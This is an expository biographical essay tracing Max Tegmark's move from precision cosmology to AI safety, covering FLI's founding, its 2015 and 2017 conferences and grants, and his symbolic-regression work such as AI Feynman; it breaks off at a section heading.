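# Max Tegmark's move from cosmology into AI safety

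## Tegmark's career in cosmology, and how influence on machine learning can be measured

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent about 25 years on cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, and then moved into artificial intelligence (AI) by two routes. In March 2014 he cofounded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. Around 2016 he turned his MIT research group to machine learning. Years of organizing do not guarantee influence, so the question for both routes is whether machine learning researchers took up what he offered.

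### From Stockholm to MIT

Tegmark grew up in Stockholm, where he earned degrees in economics in 1989 and physics in 1990. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and finished his doctorate in 1994. After research posts in Munich and at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he joined the University of Pennsylvania, which gave him tenure in 2003. He moved to MIT in September 2004. According to his MIT biography, he worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for the first quarter-century of his career, and now mainly studies the physics of intelligence, biological and artificial.

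Tegmark specialized in precision cosmology, which uses measurements to determine the free parameters of a model of the universe. These are numbers, such as the density of matter, that must be measured because the theory doesn't specify them. When he began his doctorate, cosmologists had few measurements to work with. That changed in 1992, when the COBE satellite team found faint ripples in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Within a few years, cosmologists had too much data to analyze easily. In 1997 Tegmark, Taylor and Heavens calculated how severe the problem would become in *Karhunen-Loève Eigenvalue Problems in Cosmology*. The standard way to fit parameters to n measurements requires a computer to invert an n-by-n table of numbers for every combination of values it tries, and the time for each inversion grows as n cubed. An earlier analysis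 of COBE data by Tegmark and a colleague used 4,038 data points. A future satellite might map ten million pixels, so one inversion would take about fifteen billion times as long.

The solution was Fisher information, a tool from information theory and statistics. Let L be the probability that a model with parameter θ gives to the data, and let F be the average curvature (the second derivative) of −ln L at the true value of θ. A large F means that the fit gets worse quickly as θ moves away from the true value. No unbiased method can estimate θ with a standard error below 1/√F. With several unknown parameters, F becomes a matrix, and the minimum error for parameter i becomes √(F⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. This is usually higher than it would be if the other parameters were known, because a change in one parameter can mimic a change in another. If two parameters affect the data in exactly the same way, the minimum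 error is infinite. Cosmologists can use F to forecast how precisely an experiment will measure the parameters before anyone builds it. They can also use it to test data compression. If F barely drops when the data are reduced to far fewer numbers, the compression has lost almost no information about the parameters.

### The 1998 standard ruler

In *Cosmic Complementarity* (1998), Eisenstein, Hu and Tegmark applied this reasoning to the Hubble constant (the present rate of expansion) and the density of matter. The microwave background separates these two parameters badly because it fixes the density multiplied by the square of the Hubble constant. If one is higher, the other is lower, and the geometry of space or the dark energy is adjusted to match, the sky looks nearly the same.

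Cosmologists can measure the Hubble constant with a standard ruler, an object of known length. The early universe was a hot plasma, and sound waves ran outward from every spot that was slightly denser than its surroundings. When the plasma cooled into neutral gas, the waves stopped, and each left behind a shell of ordinary matter with a radius, in today's terms, of about 150 megaparsecs (roughly 490 million light years). Galaxies later formed a little more often on those shells, so pairs of galaxies should be slightly more common at that separation. To use this radius as a ruler, cosmologists can calculate its length from the microwave background and compare that with how large it looks in a survey of galaxies.

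The three let twelve parameters vary in the forecast. They assumed a Hubble constant of 65 and found that the planned MAP satellite alone, with polarization data, would measure it with an error of 23. Adding the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a planned map of about a million galaxies, cut the error to 2.9. The improvement depended on ordinary matter making up a large enough share of all matter. They assumed 14 percent; at 1.4 percent the combined error would have been 12.

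In 2005 Eisenstein, Zehavi and colleagues, including Tegmark, found the excess of galaxy pairs at the predicted separation in a sample of 46,748 galaxies (*Detection of the Baryon Acoustic Peak in the Large-Scale Correlation Function*). Twenty years later Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues used the same separation to measure distances with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (*DESI DR2 Results II*, 2025). Combined with the microwave background, their results favor a dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) that changes over time, at 3.1 standard deviations. That is suggestive but below the level physicists usually require for a discovery. Eisenstein is also an author of the 2025 paper, but Tegmark is not.

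### The mathematical universe and the Foundational Questions Institute

Alongside the surveys, Tegmark pursued a much stranger idea, which he first wrote up in 1997 and argued at length in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007). He assumes that an external reality exists independently of humans. He reasons that a complete description of it would have to avoid human concepts, and so would consist only of abstract items and the relations between them, which is what mathematicians mean by a structure. He concludes that the physical world *is* a mathematical structure, whereas most physicists would say only that mathematics describes it. On this view, every other mathematical structure is as real as ours. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007), his plain-language version, he compares the history of the universe to a film and the structure to the entire DVD.

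Tegmark's argument depends on the step from saying that a mathematical structure describes the world to saying that the world is that structure. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a philosophical critique, rejects this step. One can accept the argument's premise, and that reality has a description free of anything subjective, and still conclude only that the world instantiates a structure. A chessboard, for example, instantiates an eight-by-eight grid but is made of wood.

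Other critics attacked the idea on scientific grounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, praised the writing of Tegmark's 2014 book on the subject but complained that no finding could count against its thesis. Simple, elegant laws of physics would count as a sign that nature is mathematical, and ugly, arbitrary ones as a sign that our universe is a random pick among the structures that permit life. Nobody knows how to weigh one structure against another, so the hypothesis also yields no probabilities to check. Aaronson called it "devoid of content". In The New York Times, the mathematician Edward Frenkel wrote of "science fiction and mysticism". The harshest critic, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2014), described Tegmark's career as a mix of reputable science and "grandiose nonsense" in *Our Mathematical Universe*,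 a blog post that shares its title with the book.

Tegmark had anticipated that his 1997 paper could hurt his career. By Woit's account, three journals rejected it, and Tegmark timed its publication for just after he had secured his Princeton post so that it would be less prominent on his CV when he next looked for a job. In 1998 a senior colleague warned him by email that his "crackpot papers" were not helping him.

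Woit also attributed the respectful hearing that physicists gave the multiverse ideas partly to money. In 2005 Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which makes grants for research on the foundations of physics and cosmology. Its seed funding came from the John Templeton Foundation, which aims to reconcile science and religion. Woit puts the sum at nearly $9 million, but the more common figure is $6.2 million. Tegmark said that the money came with no strings attached, and Sean Carroll, a physicist who has criticized the Templeton Foundation, was satisfied that the institute was independent. Since 2006 FQXi has awarded 234 grants worth $27 million, and it runs essay contests that anyone can enter.

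By 2014 Tegmark had spent nearly a decade raising money for questions that many of his colleagues thought disreputable, and getting serious people to discuss them. Aaronson, in the comment where he first dismissed the hypothesis, also called him a wonderful conference organizer and "an absolute master at finding common ground with his intellectual opponents". The book came out in January 2014, and reviewers were still arguing about it when FLI started in March. A machine learning researcher who looked him up that spring would have found both his organizing and his crackpot papers, neither of which made him less of an outsider to the field.

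### Machine learning, and AI safety in 2014

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. The kind most important to Tegmark's later work is the neural network, which does a lot of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the total after a fixed adjustment, such as replacing any negative total with zero. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 5 and its weights are 3 and −1, the total is 1, and it passes on 1. If the second weight were −2, the total would be −4, and it would pass on 0.

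The network's parameters are its weights and a few similar constants. These stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers its units pass along while processing a particular input, so they differ for every input.

Training sets a neural network's parameters, which usually start out random. The computer runs examples through the network, scores how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which way to move each parameter to improve the score, and moves them all a little in that direction. It repeats this, often millions of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It can write text by predicting one piece after another.

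A cosmologist will recognize training a large language model as fitting parameters to data, but the scale changes the problem. Each of the twelve parameters in the 1998 forecast stood for a known physical quantity. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. A model can fit its data very well even if the people who trained it can't explain what it is doing.

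AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. In 2014 it was a small field, and much of the work took place outside machine learning, in places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* that summer. He argued that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could be hard to stop, even without malice. In the same year Tegmark put his name to a Huffington Post article about AI with his fellow physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the only one of the four who worked in AI.

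Many machine learning researchers found all this remote. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and one of the best-known people in the field, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The nearest thing to a poll of the field from those years found more concern. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything) would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But only 170 of the 549 people contacted replied, and two of the four groups came from conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, which attract people who already care about the question. Large surveys of researchers who published at the main machine learning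 conferences began only in 2016. The view that most of the field ignored or doubted AI safety in 2014 is probably right, but nobody measured it at the time, so it rests on what prominent researchers said and what the field worked on.

### Four measures of traction

Traction means uptake by machine learning researchers, and four kinds of evidence bear on it.

Participation, meaning who attended the conferences, signed the letters or took the grants, is the easiest sign of influence to count. It also requires the least commitment, since signing a letter takes a minute and a grant pays the person who accepts it. Woit's complaint about FQXi applies to any organizer with money to hand out, because attendance then partly reflects the money. Participation is stronger evidence when it comes from people who had earlier disagreed or who stood to lose something by taking part.

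Influence can also be measured by reuse, which is harder to buy. Researchers outside Tegmark's group may have built on a method of his, tried it on their own problems, or tested and rejected it. Rejection after a test still counts, because someone thought the claim worth testing. A citation in a long list of related work counts for very little. By this measure, the standard ruler was about as influential as an idea can be.

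Tegmark's students and coauthors take methods and concerns with them to their next jobs. Citation counts miss this kind of influence, such as when a former student runs a safety team at an AI company. But many talented MIT students were going to AI companies anyway, so what a former student did there, and whether it resembled their work with Tegmark, is better evidence of his influence than the employer's name.

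The last measure of influence is whether researchers came to rate the risks higher and whether companies and laboratories changed what they do. FLI exists to bring about such changes, but they are the hardest to trace to one person.

The field pays far more attention to AI risk in 2026 than it did in 2014, but it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to those who raised the subject early. AI systems also became much more capable in those years, and that alone could have worried researchers. Other people were making the same case, with their own books and their own money. Researchers who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI risk are also more likely than their colleagues to be concerned already, so the meeting may not be the reason for their concern afterwards.

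The 1998 paper made a difference, though a smaller one than the success of the ruler method would suggest. Physicists had predicted the imprint of sound waves on the distribution of matter as early as 1970, and by 2003 several groups were working out how to use it to study dark energy. Without the 1998 paper, cosmologists would probably have had the ruler anyway, perhaps a few years later.

Evidence that Tegmark caused a change has to connect him to it. For example, a researcher might say which meeting changed her mind, or a company might adopt a rule whose wording follows a proposal he circulated. A comparison between people he reached and similar people he did not would be stronger evidence, but it is rarely available for conferences because organizers don't invite people at random.

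## 2014–2017: founding the Future of Life Institute and bringing AI researchers together

Tegmark traces his move into AI to his New Year's resolution for 2014. As he recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017), he forbade himself to complain about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, he had worried that technology was gaining power faster than people were learning to manage it, and he included a chapter about this in *Our Mathematical Universe*, his 2014 book on physics.

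In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, Wiblin and Harris (2022) date the resolution to 1 January 2015 and credit it with leading to FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico. That can't be right, because the conference opened on 2 January 2015 after most of a year of preparation, and Tegmark was already in Puerto Rico for the new year. The introduction is almost certainly a year off, since the 2014 date fits the rest of the story.

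### How FLI began

During his book tour in January 2014, Tegmark planned a nonprofit with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology. She insisted that its name not sound like "Doom & Gloom Institute". They recruited Anthony Aguirre, who already ran FQXi with Tegmark, over dinner in Santa Cruz on 22 January.

The next week in London, Demis Hassabis showed Tegmark around DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis had cofounded, which Google had just bought for about $650 million. Seeing its size, Tegmark felt for the first time that its plan to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The following evening Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, agreed to give the new organization up to $100,000 a year. The day after that, Tegmark walked through the Science Museum, past Babbage's mechanical calculator and an Apollo lander, and left in tears at the thought that humans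 might be making themselves obsolete. Back in Massachusetts, he and his wife recruited Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student in statistics, as the fifth founder.

This account is Tegmark's own, from the closing chapter of a book meant to inspire people, and he tells it dramatically. But its dates are consistent, and the other founders could easily have contradicted him. None of the five founders was an established machine learning researcher.

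Tegmark also had a physicist's reason for thinking that very capable machines were possible, which he explained in the 2022 interview. He argued that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon does the processing. The brain had to evolve to assemble and repair itself, use only common atoms and run on about 25 watts, constraints that engineers can ignore. Birds evolved under similar constraints, which is why engineers built airplanes about a century before they could build a convincing mechanical bird. He concludes that there are probably easier ways to get human-level intelligence than copying the brain, and that nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level. His argument that superintelligence is possible is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish when such a machine would arrive or that it would be dangerous, which is where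 most skeptics in machine learning disagreed with him.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI's first project was the 2014 article with Hawking, Wilczek and Russell. The institute spent the rest of that year preparing a conference called *The Future of AI*, held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark wanted to move the subject "from worrying to working". Researchers had been arguing about how worried to be, and he hoped they could agree on projects to start right away, whatever their level of worry. Government agencies funded almost no work of this kind, so he also hoped to find someone who would.

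Tegmark recruited attendees by phone, calling large numbers of AI researchers until he had enough well-known names to attract the others, much as he had done with physicists for FQXi. He also kept journalists out. A few months earlier, Elon Musk had talked about space for an hour at MIT, and most of the press had reported only his answer to one student's question about AI, in which he spoke of "summoning the demon". Tegmark thought such coverage set researchers against each other. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), nobody could share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission.

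The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, covers at least 75 people. Between twenty and twenty-five of them did research in AI or machine learning at a university or a company, depending on how strictly one counts. Several were among the most prominent in the field:

- Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind.
- Ilya Sutskever of Google, who cofounded OpenAI at the end of that year.
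- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.
- Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning.
- Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference.

At least nine of the participants, however, held posts at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that had been warning about superintelligence for years, and were already worried about the risks. The rest were economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and FLI's own people, along with Google's general counsel. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, three of the best-known advocates of neural networks, aren't listed in the booklet.

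Tegmark reports "remarkable consensus" that the field needed more safety research. Bart Selman, an AI professor at Cornell, emailed him that he had never seen a better organized or more exciting scientific meeting. The discussions were confidential so that people could speak freely, and without a public record, outsiders can't check how many minds the conference changed. Tegmark makes the modest and quite plausible claim that many researchers became comfortable with the subject once they saw that respected colleagues were too.

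### The open letter and the research agenda

Before leaving, almost everyone signed a four-paragraph open letter, which FLI published on 12 January. It had more than 150 signatories at first, including Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and Russell's coauthor on the standard AI textbook. The signatories wrote that AI could bring enormous benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and that researchers should therefore study how to avoid its pitfalls. They also wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do".

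FLI's 2015 open letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, a goal that few AI researchers would oppose. Tegmark was looking for common ground, and the signatories included both people who thought AI might end the human race and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who complained that one-sided coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. The letter asked for far less than FLI's 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Signing the 2015 letter is therefore weak evidence of what a person believed about the risks, but it shows that they were willing to be publicly associated with the other signatories, which many researchers might not have been a year earlier.

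The research agenda had more substance. FLI's volunteers collected project ideas from around the world, and Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute turned them into a twelve-page document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which they revised after the conference. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the letter and the document reflected many of the priorities participants had discussed, but its assessment was not independent because Dewey was a co-author.

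Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the technical work into four parts. Suppose that a company is building a self-driving car.

- **Verification** is checking that the car does what its designers specified. If the specification is a precise rule, such as always keeping enough distance to stop, engineers can try to prove mathematically that the software never breaks it. The authors' short version was "Did I build the system right?"
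- **Validity** is the question of whether the specification was any good ("Did I build the right system?"). A car can obey "never hit a pedestrian" perfectly by swerving into cyclists.
- **Security** is keeping attackers from tampering with the car or fooling it.
- **Control** is the ability to step in after something has gone wrong. In the authors' words, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

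Verification and validity can fail independently. A car's software can be proven to follow a bad rule, which is a failure of validity, or it can break a good rule, which is a failure of verification.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also listed problems outside computer science. These included how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of a terrible accident against a large chance of a minor one, whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, who is to blame when such a weapon kills the wrong person, privacy, and the loss of jobs. The paper ended with superintelligence and cited the worry of Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, that people might one day lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. It said that existing methods wouldn't solve that problem, including simple utility functions, which give a system a single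 score to make as high as possible.

This was a shrewd arrangement because researchers who thought superintelligence was nonsense and those who took the long-term risk seriously could do the same useful work on verification, for different reasons, and publish it in the usual places. The drawback is that nobody can tell from a paper on verification whether its author had taken up AI safety or was simply doing computer science.

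### Elon Musk's ten million dollars

Musk had caught Tegmark's attention on 2 August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark contacted him, and within weeks Musk had agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend the conference and consider funding a research program.

On 27 December, a week before the conference, Musk nearly backed out. He told Tegmark over a bad phone line to Uruguay that he didn't think a safety program would work, because it might give people a false sense of security. Reckless researchers could press on and cite the program as proof that someone was handling the risks. Tegmark argued that the subject had to become respectable and that more AI researchers had to work on it. The line dropped, and Musk then emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, adding, "Maybe we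 should make it $10M?"

Tegmark tells this as a funny story with a happy ending, but the objection was good and his reply didn't really answer it. Whether safety research slows a reckless developer or reassures everyone else depends on what the developer would have done without it, which neither man could have known in 2014.

Musk announced the donation at the conference on the evening of 4 January, without naming the sum. His company SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and didn't want competing headlines, so Tegmark asked everyone there to keep quiet about it for nine days. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that applications would open on 22 January to AI researchers and to people working on the economics, law, ethics and policy of AI. In the first round FLI gave about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each, which might pay a doctoral student or a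 postdoctoral researcher for two or three years.

This was a lot of money for a subject with almost no government funding, and it weakens the letter as evidence. When the letter became public, the people who had been in San Juan already knew that a large fund was coming, and many of them were eligible to apply. Woit's complaint about FQXi applies here too, though much less to those who didn't need $190,000. Hassabis and Sutskever had Google's money behind them, and Rossi and Dietterich had reputations that joining a fashionable scare could have damaged, so their participation is stronger evidence than a long list of names.

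The best evidence that the grants had a lasting effect would be a recipient who produced useful work and stayed in the field after the money ran out. But the clearest early career story from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is that of Krakovna, one of its founders. In FLI's review of 2016, she said that she had recently joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. She had wanted to do something about such risks before she met Tegmark, and had founded a house in Massachusetts for about a dozen young idealists, so her move can't be credited entirely to him. But FLI gave her, then a statistics student, two years of close contact with the people who were hiring.

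### Overpopulation on Mars

Many researchers were unmoved by the letter. In his remark about Mars two months later, Andrew Ng was arguing that even if the problem was real, it was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it yet, and that focusing on it drew attention away from existing problems.

Russell replied that Ng's comparison left out the spending. The world's largest companies were putting billions into building more capable AI, and the equivalent for Mars would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. The research agenda contains another answer, which is that work on verification, security and control is useful long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Russell's reply is good if the investment was likely to pay off soon, which Ng doubted in 2015.

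Seven years later, Tegmark thought events had settled the question. In the 2022 interview, he described a language model that could name the capital of the state east of the one with "the mountain with the faces on it". To answer, it had to get from Mount Rushmore to South Dakota, then to Minnesota, then to Saint Paul. He said many researchers in 2015 would have called this impossible without a fundamental breakthrough in how machines reason, but companies had achieved it by adding data and computing power to fairly simple networks.

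Tegmark has a strong case on the timing, and it has become much stronger since. His case on the danger is weaker, because a system can improve faster than its critics expected without being any harder to control. His argument about control concerns how the progress happened. He had hoped that AI would take longer, and that researchers would build it by methods that let them see how it worked. Instead they got black boxes with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which he called the worst of the scenarios he had considered.

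Tegmark did largely agree with Etzioni's complaint about the press, and had banned journalists from the San Juan conference for the same reason. But his position was difficult, because Musk, whose quote had caused the trouble, was also funding the research.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held a second conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 people came. In *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described the Puerto Rico conference as a landmark and Asilomar as its sequel. The center was part of the same network as FLI, since Tallinn had cofounded both.

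At least 44 of the 75 people in the Puerto Rico booklet came back. That is a high rate for busy people and suggests that they had found the first meeting worthwhile. The newcomers are better evidence of whether FLI had reached the rest of the field. They included Bengio, LeCun and Ng, who had made his Mars remark less than two years earlier. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, also came, as did Percy Liang of Stanford, Larry Page of Google, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later cofounded the AI company Anthropic. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who study the harm that AI does to people now, were there too.

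Participants drafted a set of principles for AI. According to FLI, the organizers started from existing reports on how society should manage AI, asked participants to comment on a draft list before the meeting, and had small groups revise it at the meeting. They kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported in a final vote. The resulting 23 principles are grouped under research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

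FLI then posted the principles for others to sign. They were signed by 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, including Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei, and by 3,923 other people. The number of researchers who signed is the best available count of support for FLI within the field in those years.

LeCun signed the principles, although he has spent years, both before and after signing, rejecting the idea that AI threatens human survival. One of the longer-term principles covers catastrophic and existential risks, and it commits signatories to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can sign this in good conscience while believing that almost no planning is needed. A rule that keeps only principles 90 percent of people will accept tends to favor wording like this.

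The 2015 letter left superintelligence to its attached document. Two years later, leading researchers signed principles that openly mentioned it, along with existential risk and the danger of companies cutting corners on safety as they race each other. The researchers probably didn't believe much more than before, but they no longer thought the subject embarrassing to discuss. Tegmark had set out to make it respectable, and by January 2017 he had come much of the way, with help from Bostrom, Russell and the visible progress of AI. However, the principles placed no obligation on companies and had no enforcement, so a laboratory could sign them and carry on as before.

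### *Life 3.0*

Tegmark wrote the epilogue to his second popular book, "Life 3.0", on the flight home from Asilomar, and the book came out later in 2017. The title is his name for life that can redesign its own body as well as its own mind. Bacteria can do neither within a lifetime, and humans can change only what they know and how they think. Most of the book describes possible futures with advanced AI, from the attractive to the horrible, and Tegmark asks readers which they would prefer.

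Russell reviewed *Life 3.0* warmly in Nature, while Kirkus Reviews called its proposed answers to mass unemployment "a stretch". The book is weak evidence of Tegmark's influence on machine learning, because he wrote it for people outside the field. He told interviewers in 2022 that he wanted people to discuss the future with their friends instead of waiting to learn about it from a commercial. He said that knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special insight into what makes people happy.

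## 2016–2024: finding formulas in data, from AI Feynman to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2016, between FLI's two conferences, Tegmark moved his MIT research group from physics to machine learning. In an early 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that his physics colleagues were polite but seemed to think he had lost his mind. He and a few others gradually got more of the department interested. By the time of the interview, his colleagues no longer gave him odd looks, and the group of interested physicists had a five-year, $20 million National Science Foundation grant for a center on AI and physics, shared with neighboring universities. The grant is good evidence that physicists had come to accept machine learning. What happened to the group's papers is the evidence on whether machine learning researchers wanted anything from physicists.

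### Why small networks can be enough

Tegmark entered the field with *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), written with Henry Lin, a physicist at Harvard, and David Rolnick, a mathematician at MIT. They asked how neural networks can work so well despite being so small. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and each photograph has a million gray pixels with 256 possible shades. A rule that gave an arbitrary answer for each possible image would be a list with 256 to the millionth power entries, far more than the universe's roughly 10⁷⁸ atoms. Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters sort such pictures quite well. Mathematicians had long known that some neural network can approximate any smooth function, but their theorems allow the network to be impossibly large.

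The three argued that the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all possible functions. In physics, most things affect only their neighbors, the same rules hold everywhere, and the formulas tend to be low-order polynomials, which are sums of terms that each multiply only a few variables. Small networks handle such functions well because they can multiply cheaply. Let σ be the fixed function that each unit applies to its total, let σ₂ be its second derivative at zero, and let u and v be two small numbers. Then

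σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v) ≈ 4σ₂uv.

The constant terms cancel, as do the terms proportional to u and v, leaving σ₂[(u+v)² − (u−v)²] = 4σ₂uv. Four units can therefore multiply two numbers to any desired precision if the weights first shrink the inputs enough. A network that can multiply and add can compute any polynomial.

Depth can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Lin and his coauthors proved that a network with a single layer between input and output needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers. For twenty numbers that is about a million units, while a deeper network that multiplies them in pairs needs around eighty.

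The paper explains why a small network that does the job exists, but not why training finds it, which the three listed as a separate question and set aside. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the paper as influential but argues that how networks come to find the functions that work is the more interesting puzzle. Rolnick and Tegmark studied network depth further in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017). Its reference list includes a paper that Tegmark wrote with Yann LeCun and six others, so at least one leader of the field had already collaborated with him on technical work.

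### Training a black box, then opening it

If the world is simple in this way, a network that predicts some part of it well may have learned something simple, and people might be able to extract it. Tegmark called this goal "intelligible intelligence". In *AI for physics & physics for AI* (2020), a talk at MIT, he distinguished it from explainability, in which a system gives a patient some story about why it diagnosed cancer. He wanted people to understand a system well enough to have grounds for trusting it. His example of the problem was a network his group had trained to play the Atari game Breakout. It played well, and he could display all 867,488 of its parameters, but they didn't explain how it played.

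His program first trains a black box to do something well, then uses other methods to extract what it learned in a form people can read and check. He told Wiblin and Harris that scientists do the same. As a boy, Galileo could catch an apple that his father threw, because his brain had learned how thrown things move. As an adult, he described the path as a parabola, which he could explain to his colleagues and which engineers can now program into a spacecraft.

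Some researchers suspected that the second step was hopeless because neural networks get their power from being inscrutable. Tegmark calls this nonsense and gives a better explanation. If you change a random letter in an ordinary computer program, it usually stops working, and you learn nothing about which change would have been better. If you change a network's parameter slightly, the output changes slightly, so the computer can always calculate which direction is an improvement. That smoothness helps during training, but it doesn't require the finished network to be opaque. This is a good argument that extraction isn't impossible in principle, but it leaves open whether every network has a short, readable equivalent, and nobody has written one for recognizing a cat.

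Safety was a motive from the beginning. Tegmark's usual examples are the automated control system on Boeing's 737 MAX and the trading software at Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. Both were fairly simple systems whose owners trusted them without understanding them. He expects the same mistake to be much worse with superintelligence. In *Max Tegmark*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, he writes that he would trust such a system only if he could prove it was beneficial, because no amount of intelligence lets it do the impossible. Extracting programs from networks so that they could be verified became a separate project in 2023.

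In an early attempt, Tegmark and his student Tailin Wu tested a program on a simulated ball bouncing around a box in which different forces acted in different regions. The program divided the box into four regions without being given that number, fitted a simple rule to each, and rounded a number such as 1.99999 to 2 when that gave a shorter description of the data. By Tegmark's account, its predictions across 100 such worlds were about a billion times more accurate than those of a simple neural network. He admitted that they had "kind of cheated" by giving the program the ball's coordinates. A person had already decided what to measure, which is often the hard part of physics.

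### How AI Feynman works

In 2022, Tegmark described AI Feynman, a program he wrote with Silviu-Marian Udrescu of his MIT group, as his favorite project so far. Tegmark's own FQXi was among its funders. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) addresses symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a table of data. Each row of the table gives values for some input variables and, in the last column, the result. If the formula only multiplies each input by a constant and adds up the products, the problem is easy, and engineers solve it every day. In general it is very hard, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Trying them all in order could take a computer longer than the age of the universe.

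Udrescu and Tegmark's program tries a series of methods in order of increasing computation. Newton's law of gravity can illustrate all of them. The force between two bodies depends on nine inputs: the gravitational constant, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body.

The program begins with dimensional analysis. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so a force can't equal a mass plus a distance. The program can therefore combine the inputs into ratios without units, such as one mass divided by the other, which cuts the nine variables to six.

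Next it tries polynomials up to the fourth degree, which takes little time because finding the best coefficients only requires solving a system of linear equations. If no polynomial fits, it uses brute force, writing formulas as strings of symbols and testing every valid string, from the shortest up, until one fits or time runs out. When several fit, it favors the shortest, since a long formula can match the data by accident. It also tries both methods again after squaring the output, taking its logarithm, or applying another simple function. The formula for the distance between two points, for example, contains a square root and becomes a polynomial when squared.

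If all this fails, the program trains a neural network on the table. The network supplies values that the table lacks, and nobody tries to interpret its inner workings. For instance, to test whether a result depends only on the difference between two inputs, the program adds the same amount to both and checks whether the result changes. The table almost never contains the shifted row, but a well-trained network can estimate it. If the result stays the same, the program replaces the two columns with a single column for the difference and starts again with a smaller problem. It also tests whether the result depends only on the sum, product or ratio of two inputs. Physicists call these properties symmetries.

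The network can also be used to test whether a formula splits into parts that share no variables, a property Udrescu and Tegmark call separability. For example, f(m, r) = m/r² is the pull of a body of mass m at distance r, leaving out the constant. If f is a function of m multiplied by a function of r, swapping the r values between two rows doesn't change the product of their results. For the rows (2, 1) and (8, 2), f is 2 both times, so the product is 4. Swapping the r values gives f(2, 2) = ½ and f(8, 1) = 8, and the product is still 4. A formula that doesn't split in this way fails the test. With f = m + r, the product is 3 × 10 = 30 before the swap and 4 × 9 = 36 after it.

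The program makes this comparison for every row, using the average of each variable as the fixed second row. Because the network is only an approximation, the two sides never match exactly, so the program accepts a split if the typical mismatch is less than ten times the network's error. It then has two smaller tables and starts over on each as a new problem.

In the gravity example, symmetry tests reduce the six remaining variables to four. The separability test then splits the masses from the distances. A polynomial fits the mass part immediately, and another fits the distance part once the program takes its reciprocal. The search took about 100 minutes.

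### One hundred equations, and then real data

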